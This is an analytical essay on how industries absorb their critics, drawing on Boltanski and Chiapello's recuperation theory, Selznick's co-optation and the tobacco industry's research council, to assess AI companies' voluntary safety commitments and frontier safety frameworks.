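# How Industries Absorb Their Critics, and What This Predicts for AI Companies' Safety Commitments

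## What AI companies have promised and why past industries are a guide

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees objected to its work on a Pentagon project, and removed the promise in February 2025. Companies in many industries have answered criticism by borrowing their critics' vocabulary, hiring some of them, consulting others, and writing policies that grant a demand in whole or in part. Absorption here refers to all of these responses, whether or not the company's conduct changes.

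When a company absorbs its critics, it sometimes reforms and sometimes regains its good name while carrying on much as before. AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023, but most are too recent, or depend on events too uncertain, to judge by results alone. Garment brands wrote codes of conduct after campaigns against sweatshops, and chemical manufacturers drew up a shared safety programme after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Researchers have had decades to check what came of such efforts. AI differs from clothes and chemicals in ways that weaken the comparison, but the records of these older industries are the best available evidence on what tends to follow such promises.

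### Whose approval the companies need

Sociologists define legitimacy as a general belief, among the people an organisation depends on, that its actions are acceptable. AI companies depend first on their staff. Few people can train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and those who can have their pick of employers. Google responded to pressure from its employees by writing its pledge and leaving the Pentagon project. Customers also matter, because a business that builds a product on another company's model takes on the model's faults and perhaps the liability for them. Investors want to know what an accident or a new law would cost. Regulators decide whether voluntary measures are enough.

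*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists regulators, investors and business customers among those who can use outside assessments of safety policies. It also cites research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators.

Two audiences can react very differently to the same act. In late November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, held back its next model on safety grounds and its shares rose, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Meanwhile the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally, was growing more critical of it. Shareholders may have taken the delay as a sign of how strong the unreleased model was, so the rise in share price doesn't establish that they reward caution.

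### The promises made to governments

The first large set of promises dates from July 2023, when the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law obliged the companies to make, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, which makes 16 by the count of Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, the companies promised to:

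1. attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, with outside experts taking part (the trade calls this red-teaming);
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. give users a way to recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance by watermark;
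6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they fared in safety tests;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These promises are very different in kind. An outsider can check whether a company pays people for reporting flaws. The eighth item is something an AI company would probably advertise anyway.

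Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration presented them as a first step towards binding law but set up no way of monitoring them in the meantime. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

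At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to assess the risks of its strongest models before release and, "as appropriate", during training. Each would also publish a safety framework that set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable unless mitigated, and say what it would do if a model reached them. In the strongest clause, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They were to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields (*Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*).

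That clause goes much further than anything in the 2023 list. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one that set them very high could keep the promise without ever changing its plans.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a newer White House accord, dated 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and takes it to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Independent audits are the kind of check that the 2023 commitments lacked. The accord is two months old, so there is little evidence to judge it by.

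### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its strongest models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The idea came largely from outside the companies. METR, a research non-profit then called ARC Evals, developed it in 2023 and advised Anthropic, which published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by the end of 2025.

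Most frameworks have four parts. A capability threshold is an ability that would make severe harm much more likely, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluation tests whether the model has that ability. If it does, the company must have safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests or defences against theft of the model's weights. The consequence of a missing safeguard is usually a delay or a halt.

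Not every company's framework includes every part. METR found safeguards on released models in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds and conditions for halting release in nine each, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven included a stated intention to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. That last gap could undermine the other commitments, because a weaker test may miss a threshold that the model has already crossed.

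A threshold and a safeguard together form an if-then commitment: if a model has dangerous capability X, then safeguard Y must be in place. In the policy published by Anthropic (2023), for example, a model has X for biological weapons if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Suppose the company tests a new model by giving two groups of volunteers the same planning exercise, one group with the model and the other with ordinary internet access. If both groups do about equally well, the test gives no sign of X and the usual precautions apply. If the group with the model does far better, Y is required. Y means security good enough that criminals are unlikely to steal the weights, strong controls on misuse, and intensive attempts by experts to get round those controls before release. If Y is not ready, the company has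 committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models.

In practice, applying this seemingly mechanical rule has depended on the company's judgement. Anthropic used that judgement cautiously in May 2025, when it switched on its stricter protections at the launch of Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the line. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment when it revised the policy in February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

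Some of this has since become law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, which they still write themselves. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

### The critics and what they want

People who criticise AI companies agree on little else. Researchers worried about catastrophe, some of whom work or have worked at the companies, want developers to hold back any model that nobody can show to be under control. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI then said that development needed to slow down, as Huamani and Chan reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Campaigners for a pause or slowdown want governments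 to impose one. Team Human, a movement that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, demands an international agreement, which no single company could grant.

Other critics, often civil-society groups, focus on existing harms such as discrimination, surveillance and damage to children. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had given up commitments on surveillance and human rights as well as on weapons. Labour groups raise concerns about jobs, pay and conditions, and sometimes about the purpose of the work, as Google employees did in 2018.

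Other people think the risks are overstated, and object that safety promises slow useful products down or invite rules that small competitors cannot afford. Supporters of voluntary standards sometimes take similar positions without sharing this view of the risks. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the September accord "in many ways a positive step" and lists questions it leaves open.

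A company can therefore absorb one group of critics but not another, so whether critics have won depends on which critics one means. The White House commitments of 2023 covered bias and privacy as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The frameworks that followed deal mostly with catastrophic risks. In METR's list of the threats that each of the twelve frameworks covers, only Cohere's and Nvidia's include discrimination. This does not prove that the other companies neglect such harms. Anthropic, for example, wrote in 2023 that its policy complemented separate work on bias and privacy.

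The line between critic and company is not always clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for AI legislation as Anthropic's chief executive, and recalls working on AI's risks in 2016, before the company existed. When someone with that history uses the language of AI safety, it is odd to say that the company borrowed it, though what the company then does with that language is a separate question.

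### Telling the outcomes apart

Scholars and activists have several names for what can happen after a company takes in its critics. The names overlap in everyday use, but they differ in what changes: the people, the words, the practice or the results. Washing here covers both greenwashing, which makes a firm or product look environmentally better than it is, and its AI counterpart, safetywashing. Decoupling takes up two rows because a gap can open at two different points.

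| | People | Words | Practice | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recuperation** | Need not change | The criticism becomes part of the company's case for itself | May change, but the thing criticised goes on | The thing criticised is easier to defend |
| **Co-optation** | Critics join the staff, take funding or sit on advisory bodies | Critics may soften theirs | Changes little on the points that matter most to the critics | The company faces weaker opposition |
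| **Decoupling of policy and practice** | Sometimes a new office or officer | A new policy | Departs from the policy | Little or no improvement |
| **Decoupling of means and ends** | Sometimes new specialists | A new policy | Follows the policy | The harm continues anyway |
| **Washing** | Need not change | Flattering claims, often true but selective | Falls short of the impression given | Worse than the audience believes |
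| **Genuine reform** | May change | May change | Changes in substance | The harm falls |

More than one row can apply to a company at once. For example, it might reform its security while overstating what its safety tests can establish. Different rows can also apply at different times. Google changed its practice in 2018 by leaving the Pentagon project, but withdrew the pledge after more than six years.

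Suppose that an AI company publishes a framework, hires a well-known critic to run it and announces that safety comes first. That news is compatible with every row of the table, so outsiders have to judge which row applies from what they can see. They see the company's words at once and usually learn who has joined. They see only the part of its practice that the company discloses or its staff reveal. Results are even harder to judge, because the frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never there.

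## Recuperation: how criticism becomes a company's own justification

A company recuperates a criticism when it makes the criticism part of its justification for the thing criticised. The idea comes from the Situationists, a small group of artists and revolutionaries active mostly in France from 1957 to 1972. They called it *récupération*, a French word also used for salvaging scrap. Guy Debord, their leading theorist, argued in *The Society of the Spectacle* (1967) that modern economies sell people images of life in place of life, and that even dissatisfaction becomes something to sell. A simple example would be an advertiser using a revolutionary slogan to sell jeans.

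Debord wrote polemic, and he left it unclear who recuperates criticism and why some criticisms are easier to recuperate than others. Luc Boltanski, a sociologist, and Eve Chiapello, who taught at a business school, tried to answer both questions in *Le nouvel esprit du capitalisme* (1999). They wanted to know why France, after a decade of strikes and revolt that began in 1968, saw so little resistance in the 1980s, when jobs became less secure and inequality grew.

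### Why profit needs a justification from outside

The model starts from a minimal definition of capitalism: the unlimited accumulation of capital by peaceful means. Capital is invested for a profit, which is then reinvested, and no amount is ever enough. Employees give up ownership of what they make and work under someone else's orders, and few of them will ever make a large profit. Pay and the fear of unemployment can get people to come to work, but firms also need their managers and engineers to show initiative, which is hard to force.

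Economists offer some general reasons for taking part in capitalism, such as material progress, efficiency and political freedom. In *El nuevo espíritu del capitalismo*, the Spanish edition of their book, Boltanski and Chiapello (2002) doubt that contributing to GDP motivates employees much. People want more personal reasons: some excitement in their work, some security for themselves and their children, and grounds for thinking the system is fair. They call a set of such reasons a "spirit of capitalism", a phrase they take from Max Weber.

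Accumulation contains no idea of fairness, so its defenders have to find one elsewhere. Critics are a good source because they have already said in public what others find wrong. In *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, an article that summarises their book of the same name, Boltanski and Chiapello (2006) write, "Capitalism needs its enemies". Their example is the order after the Second World War, when capitalist countries gave the state a large role in the economy, as communists and fascists had done.

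The justification also constrains the company. A firm that defends its pay scales by saying it promotes on merit needs a promotion procedure that more or less does so, and employees can complain when it doesn't. The political writer Jim Wolfreys sees this as the difference between a system's "spirit" and the Marxist notion of ideology, because the system has to deliver on the promises in its "spirit".

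### Two kinds of critic

Boltanski and Chiapello find that critics of capitalism have made four complaints that have hardly changed in two centuries. Critics say that it makes life inauthentic, denies people freedom and creativity, produces poverty and inequality, and rewards selfishness. Boltanski and Chiapello call the first two complaints the artistic critique, which developed among nineteenth-century bohemians. They call the last two the social critique, which has been made mainly by the labour movement.

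The two critiques have usually come from different people, who haven't always liked each other. To a socialist, an artist's individualism can look like another form of selfishness. Boltanski and Chiapello think it nearly impossible to combine all four complaints in one coherent theory. Critics may therefore welcome a change that removes their own grievance without noticing that it worsens someone else's.

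### Tests, and what criticism does to them

The model's central term is the "test", a procedure that measures people against each other and so helps settle who gets what. Examinations, job interviews and wage negotiations are all tests. A test is legitimate if it specifies in advance what it measures and keeps other advantages from affecting the result. A Latin examination should measure Latin, so a pupil should gain nothing from having a father who knows the examiner.

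Some critics accept a test but want it run properly. If they present evidence that a school's examiners favour certain names, the school can hardly go on claiming to reward merit unless it proves them wrong or makes the papers anonymous. More radical critics want to abolish the test or replace it.

Criticism can then have three effects. It may discredit the old justification, so that people stop believing in it and put less into their work. It may force a real improvement, because the more people a criticism convinces, the less they will accept words alone and the more the firm has to change its procedures. Or those who would lose most from a stricter test may evade it by changing the arrangement so that the test no longer applies. For example, a company under pressure to share more of its income with its workers can move production to a region with low wages and weak labour law. It can then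 bargain less without having to argue against fair wage bargaining, which would look bad.

Boltanski and Chiapello call such moves displacements. They are often small, local and hard to see, and critics who have spent years learning to fight over one procedure don't at first know what to say about its replacement. An AI company could do something similar. If it promised to let outsiders test every model before release, then kept its strongest models for internal use, it would not break the promise, but outsiders would no longer test the models that mattered most.

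### How French employers answered 1968

In 1968 protesters made both critiques at once. Student uprisings set off a general strike that a review of the book in New Left Review calls the largest in world history. Workers in the CGT, a union close to the Communist Party, mostly pressed for better pay and security. Technicians, engineers and executives, often through the rival CFDT union, wanted autonomy and a share in running their firms.

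Employers first tried to settle the social demands and flatly rejected the artistic ones. Between about 1968 and 1973 they negotiated with the unions under state supervision. The lowest wages rose, pay gaps narrowed, and national agreements strengthened job security. These gains cost employers a good deal, but the unrest went on.

Around 1975, with profits down after the first oil crisis, employers' organisations began to listen to the demand for autonomy. Large companies tried self-managing teams and flexible hours, at first almost haphazardly. The employers' organisations then spread whatever had worked, with help from sociologists and from consultants who had come out of the 1968 movement. Firms also split into small units linked by contracts, and relied more on temporary staff and subcontractors.

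The artistic critique was easier for firms to take up because they could benefit from granting much of it. Employees who organise their own work can be more productive, and a firm made of small units can shed workers more easily. Higher wages and permanent contracts offered no such benefits. The difference had little to do with moderation, since Boltanski and Chiapello regard the artistic critique as in some ways the more radical. It rejects the whole commercial way of life, whereas the social critique can accept industry and growth and dispute how the proceeds are shared.

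The new arrangements weakened both groups of critics. Unions had organized to face large, integrated firms, and lost influence when those firms broke up. Many of the artistic critics were satisfied with what they had won, and some joined the governing elite after the Socialists took power in 1981. Meanwhile, work became more precarious and the share of income going to capital rose. Social criticism revived only in the 1990s, most visibly in the strikes of late 1995.

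### What the management texts show

The evidence that the justification itself changed comes from two sets of French-language management texts, one published between 1959 and 1969 and the other between 1989 and 1994. Each set contains about 50 texts and 500 pages. Consultants wrote most of the texts, for professional rather than academic reviews. Boltanski and Chiapello chose passages that describe the firm and the good manager in general terms, because such writing explains how managers ought to behave and why.

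For both sets, they asked what problem the writers saw, what they recommended and what they rejected. The writers of the 1960s worried about frustrated managers and the bureaucracy of giant firms. They recommended decentralisation, promotion on merit and management by objectives, but kept the hierarchy. The writers of the 1990s rejected hierarchy as a form of domination. They wanted to liberate all employees and described firms as networks of projects led by coaches and visionaries. A career in one company gave way to "employability", the experience a person carries from one project to the next.

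Boltanski and Chiapello then used software to count the words associated with seven ways of judging a person's worth. Six came from earlier work by Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot. Boltanski and Chiapello added the seventh, the network logic, because the other six did not fully describe the texts of the 1990s.

| Logic | Who or what it values | 1960s count | 1990s count |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Industrial | Efficiency and professional skill | 6,764 | 4,972 |
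| Network | Contacts, mobility and new projects | 1,114 | 3,996 |
| Market | Success in competition | 1,841 | 2,207 |
| Domestic | Rank, tradition and personal loyalty | 2,033 | 1,404 |
| Inspirational | Creativity and authenticity | 774 | 1,366 |
| Civic | Those who speak for the group | 1,216 | 793 |
| Renown | The esteem of others | 479 | 768 |

The two sets of texts are similar in size, so the counts are roughly comparable. Inspirational language rose by about three quarters and civic language fell by about a third, which suggests that the language of justification had shifted. Network language more than tripled, but this is weaker evidence because the category was made to fit the later texts, whereas the other two already existed.

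In a preface to the English edition of Boltanski and Chiapello's *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (2018), Chiapello warns against reading those two changes as a rise in the artistic critique and a fall in the social critique, because the critiques have a content of their own that the categories do not capture. She also points out that she and Boltanski analysed only management writing. They never applied the same procedure to the critics' own writings, so the counts can't show that managers got their new vocabulary from the critics. That part of the argument rests on the history of what employers and consultants did after 1968.

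### The cycle, and the ecological critique

Chiapello has since extended the model into a longer cycle of recuperation. Criticism builds until managers can no longer count on people's cooperation, a state she calls a crisis of governability. Managers and governments try responses and build some of the critics' demands into a new way of working. The critics lose their target or motive, but the new arrangement then causes its own harms, and criticism starts again.

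She looked for earlier turns of this cycle and found that two critiques were not enough to explain them. She added a conservative critique, partly hostile to modern life, to account for the first spirit of capitalism and the way out of the 1930s crisis. She also added an ecological critique, which was prominent in the 1970s but had no role in the book. *Criticisms of capitalism budgeting and the double enrolment*, a study of French writings from the 1930s and 1950s, finds a similar link between management and reform in budgetary control, whose promoters drew on the reforming ideas of their day. People with different aims could unite behind the tool without agreeing on its purpose.

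Chiapello thinks the ecological critique was especially active in companies in the early 2000s, through the movement for corporate social responsibility. As a business-school teacher, she tried to make managers "agents of recuperation" by confronting them with critiques of capitalism, so she evidently saw some value in the process. But she came to suspect that financial methods now shape how people define social and environmental problems, so that reforms often strengthen the power of finance.

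Ecological criticism is a hard case for the model because some critics object to growth itself. Micarelli's *Spirito del capitalismo e critica ecologista* (2025) treats the dispute over development as central to the struggle between this critique and the spirit of capitalism. A firm may save money by cutting its energy use, but it gives up sales if it agrees to produce less. "Sustainable development" appeals to firms because it keeps development as a goal.

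The absorption has not been complete, either. *Is corporate social responsibility a new spirit of capitalism?* applies Boltanski and Chiapello's method to management books on the subject. According to the study, these books have the main features of a spirit of capitalism but deal poorly with security and fairness, and it is doubtful that they can persuade people to change how corporations work. Ecological criticism has also persisted, and in part become more radical, since companies adopted green vocabulary. Chiapello herself says the model assumes that a successful critique is "recuperated and thereby disarmed", but here companies seem to have recuperated the criticism without disarming it.

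### A claim that can be tested

Boltanski and Chiapello write that firms partly answer their critics without giving up accumulation or profit. It follows that when critics make several demands, companies will adopt those compatible with growth and drop or redefine those that would limit it.

French employers granted expensive demands between 1968 and 1973, when they were facing strikes and disorder, so the claim has to be about which concessions last. Companies may make expensive concessions under heavy pressure, but they can be expected to look for ways around them later and to keep the ones that pay for themselves.

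We can test the idea of recuperation on two demands, "make AI safe" and "do not build it." A company that agreed not to build AI would have to give up the business. Making AI safe requires testing, safeguards and research, which cost money but also reassure business customers and give the company something to show regulators.

The outcome so far is much as the claim predicts. AI companies have adopted the language of safety and at least some of the practice in the pledges and frameworks they have issued since 2023. Safety has also become a reason to build AI, on the argument that if someone is going to develop dangerous AI anyway, it had better be people who take the danger seriously. This is recuperation in the strict sense, because a company can now use a warning about its technology to justify making it. The argument may still be correct, since calling it recuperated only describes how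 a company uses it.

The demand that companies not build the technology has shrunk to the if-then commitments in their safety frameworks, and Anthropic has since dropped even its promise to pause.

This is an easy success for the theory, though, because anyone could predict without it that an AI company will decline to close. A better test would be how companies respond to moderately burdensome demands, such as a fixed ceiling on the computing power used in training or an outside body with a veto over releases. And a company whose founders had themselves asked for safe AI may simply agree with the demand.

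The prediction that critics fall silent has held up less well. The AI safety community has grown more critical of Anthropic, even though Anthropic had adopted more of the community's programme than most companies. The heads of several AI companies have also called for slower development, which at first seems inconsistent with recuperation. But a company gives up less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, so the companies' actions will be better evidence than the call.

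### Objections

A fair objection to the theory is that it can explain any outcome. Under the theory, a company that refuses a demand is protecting accumulation, and one that agrees is recuperating the criticism. If the company's critics go quiet, recuperation has disarmed them, and if they come back, the cycle has started again.

Boltanski and Chiapello do set some limits on what can happen. Strong and widely convincing criticism should force improvements, exhausted criticism should let firms relax them, and evasion depends on political and technical openings. But they acknowledge that their book does not directly address what makes criticism effective in a given situation. Strikes and absenteeism roughly indicate the pressure on employers, but the model doesn't specify how much pressure leads to improvement and how much to evasion. This makes it close to unfalsifiable as a complete theory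 of how capitalism changes. Narrower claims drawn from it can be proved wrong if someone writes them down before looking at the results. The study of social responsibility used this method, and its results were mixed.

Flexible work may have weakened the unions, but it doesn't follow that employers adopted it for that purpose, or that criticism had much to do with it. Foreign competition, computers and the oil crisis might have produced the same firms without the protests of 1968. Boltanski and Chiapello accept that competition changes capitalism independently of its critics. Their best defence is the history of the experiments. If firms tried many things and employers' organisations spread the ones that worked, recuperation could happen without anybody planning it. But "worked" might mean that an experiment calmed the workforce or just that it raised profits, and the evidence doesn't show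 which.

In a blog review, *Reading :: The New Spirit of Capitalism*, Spinuzzi (2018) objects that the book attributes these changes to a single actor, capitalism, rather than to several factors in tension. Boltanski and Chiapello answer this kind of objection by saying that their model describes people acting under uncertainty, and their account of France does include employers, unions and consultants. But they also write that capitalism itself needs, finds and survives things, and those sentences are harder to defend.

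Spinuzzi suggests that a corpus of management writing will favour novelties, because few people write new books about bureaucracies that already run well. This bias matters more for describing how most firms operated in the 1990s than for comparing the texts with those of the 1960s, which presumably favoured novelty too, and what counted as new had clearly changed. Boltanski and Chiapello estimate that the practices praised in the later texts affected about 20% of French establishments, including the largest. They expect similar processes in other industrial countries but claim no universal validity, and they note that Britain under Thatcher took a different path. Chiapello has since conceded that the book paid too little attention to changes in the state. One country's history is limited evidence for a theory that people now apply to American AI companies.

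The objection that matters most to campaigners is that a concession is sometimes a victory. Low-paid French workers who got a raise after 1968 had more money, whether or not the raise also made their employers seem more legitimate. Boltanski observes that the same upheaval led to new legally protected freedoms outside the workplace, though they remain contested. It is also odd to call critics "disarmed" if they stop complaining because their grievance is gone.

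Boltanski and Chiapello insist that the effects of criticism are real. They quote the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who held that the pace of a change often matters as much as its direction. Efforts that fail to stop a development may still have slowed it and given people time to adapt. But their theory can't establish whether critics have won from the fact that a demand was adopted. That requires finding out whether the harm fell and whether it came back in another form.

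A company would be evidence against the narrower claim if it adopted a demand that clearly slowed its growth, with no law or revolt to force it, and kept to it after the pressure had eased and competitors had moved ahead. One such case might be chance, but a series of them would refute the claim. So would a pattern in which companies regularly refused cheap demands and granted expensive ones. People who do not know the outcomes should estimate the cost of each demand, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever a company agreed to must have been good for business.

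For AI, the clearest case would be a company that stopped work on a profitable model under a rule it had already published, and did not resume while rivals released theirs. Anthropic's recent decision to hold back its next model might become such a case, but after a delay of only a few days, it is not yet clear what the company would give up.

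## Co-optation: when critics are hired, funded or consulted

Co-optation brings the people who hold an idea into the organisation, whereas a company can recuperate an idea without dealing with them. The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the concept of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes his definition of co-optation as absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

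The authority had federal money and legal powers, but it was new to the valley, where farmers already had their own colleges, advisers and lobbies. Its leaders chose to work through local institutions and called this a grass-roots policy. Selznick thought the authority was adapting less to the valley's people than to institutions with the power "to smooth or block its way".

He distinguished two forms of co-optation. In the formal kind, an organisation gives outsiders a role because it needs legitimacy or a convenient way to reach the public. The authority, for example, worked with local farmers' associations to demonstrate its fertiliser. The farmers took on some of the work and responsibility, but other people made the policy. The associations made the programme easier to run and defend without changing its aims.

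In informal co-optation, an organisation gives way to outsiders who could hurt it. The authority handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. This time it gave up real power, which it could hardly admit in public while claiming to act for everyone. The colleges' allies on its staff then got it to buy less public land around its reservoirs and to side with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers.

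Outsiders can therefore also change the organisation that absorbs them if they have enough power, but probably not if they bring only a good reputation. A rough test is what the organisation would lose if they left.

Selznick's case isn't encouraging for reformers, though. The outsiders who changed the authority were an established interest, and they made a reforming agency more conservative. *Power Plays*, a later history of the authority, re-examines his account and instead attributes the agency's early development to political conflict and "ruthless domination", so some of what he called accommodation may have been defeat.

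### The tobacco industry's research committee

In 1952 *Reader's Digest* reported on studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, and demand for cigarettes soon fell. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the manufacturers responded. By 1954 people inside the companies already accepted the studies' findings. That year the manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million readers. The company presidents who signed it accepted an interest in people's health as "a basic responsibility", ahead of every other business consideration, and promised to cooperate with those who protected public health.

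According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, convinced tobacco companies' chief executives that supporting science would be better than shunning it. Together they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay independent scientists to study tobacco and health. In *Inventing conflicts of interest*, Brandt (2012) argues that the industry's campaign depended on creating conflicts of interest between companies and universities. The resulting uncertainty undercut public health work and regulation, and other industries later copied the method.

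Distinguished scientists advised the council, and its grants paid for a good deal of sound research. By 1986 it had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. But lawyers usually decided which grants to approve, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Some went to projects that might shift the blame for lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping birds as pets.

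None of this required scientists to falsify anything. A scientist who took a grant to study the basic biology of cancer could do honest and useful work, and the companies could still cite the grant as proof that they were looking for answers. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

Tobacco companies also tried to co-opt governments. They ran programmes to discourage young people from smoking, often in partnership with public authorities, but internal documents showed that the real purpose was to fight regulation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that the programmes either had no effect or increased smoking among the young.

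The research council was formal co-optation in Selznick's terms, because the scientists lent it their reputations but had no say over how the companies sold cigarettes. An observer in 1960 would have seen eminent advisers and real papers, as at an honest foundation. Proof of the council's purpose emerged decades later through lawsuits, and the settlement that ended many of them ordered its dissolution in 1998 (*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*). A list of the proposals it had refused would have revealed that purpose much sooner.

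### University money and company ethics staff

Abdalla and Abdalla chose tobacco for comparison because they saw similar behaviour in the large technology companies, which began to pay for work on AI ethics as public opinion turned against them in the later 2010s. In 2016 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI, whose members also included universities and non-profits such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Some of the non-corporate members concluded that they had no power in the partnership and mostly served to give it legitimacy. Access Now, a human rights organisation, eventually left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the attitude of its member companies.

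Abdalla and Abdalla examined the industry funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. They found 49 such professors and could establish the funding of 33. Of those 33, 19 (58%) had at some point received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. When they also counted past jobs, internships and student fellowships, the figure rose to 32 of 33.

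These numbers show how common the ties are, but they are weak evidence that companies used them to tame critics. In the same data, 48 of the 83 professors working on any kind of AI whose funding was known (58%) had taken company money, the same share as among ethics researchers. This looks more like an industry paying for the whole field than one picking out its critics. The study didn't test whether funded professors reached gentler conclusions, or whether anyone's views changed after a grant.

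Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove intent, because no lawsuit has produced the technology companies' internal documents as lawsuits did for tobacco. They think funding distorts research anyway. If companies see fairness as a mathematical problem, academics who share that view will find grants easier to get, and the field will slowly fill with mathematical work on fairness. That seems plausible, and it's a subtler effect than bribery that would occur even if everyone involved were sincere.

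Companies hired ethics staff as well as funding outsiders. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for the people responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley firms. These employees had to make ethics fit beliefs already common in their companies: that the best engineers can be trusted to work out what is right, that social problems have technical solutions, and that whatever a company does has to make sense in the market. An ethics owner could persuade colleagues with these beliefs to accept a checklist or a training course, but would find it much harder to convince them that a profitable product shouldn't exist.

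### When the critics founded the company

AI safety differs from both of these cases because some of the critics founded the companies. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted to protect the world from badly built or badly used AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how seriously it took safety. Tobacco executives hid a danger that they privately accepted. In 2023, by contrast, Time reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

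It makes little sense to say that such companies co-opted their own founders, but they may have co-opted the researchers they hired later, and the outside groups that take their money, test their models or hope to work for them. People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether to take jobs at these companies.

People who advise critics against working with AI companies start with the problem of dependence. A safety researcher at an AI company receives a salary and shares from the business they are supposed to restrain. Researchers elsewhere may want a job there one day, or access to a model that only the company can grant, and either gives them a reason to soften their criticism. The company, in turn, can describe itself as careful, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers who might otherwise have stayed away. It can also point to its safety team when someone proposes a stricter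 law.

Some safety work has also helped sell the product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom were worried about AI's dangers, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method made language models less likely to produce something vile, and it also helped turn them into popular chatbots. It is hard to say whether this work restrained the industry or sped it up, and it may well have done both.

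The argument for joining starts with access. Insiders can examine a model months before its release and talk every day to the people who build it. Even those with little influence now might have more later, if an accident or a change of leadership makes the company more willing to listen. If every worried researcher stayed away, the companies would still build the models and fill the safety jobs with less worried people. And if a company does something reckless, only insiders can see it and tell others.

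Insiders can also refuse to go along, as Google's employees did in 2018 when they got the company out of a Pentagon project. Early in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just penalised Anthropic for ruling out the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that operate without human control, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place. The signers were asking their employers to turn down business, which is much harder than asking them to fund research.

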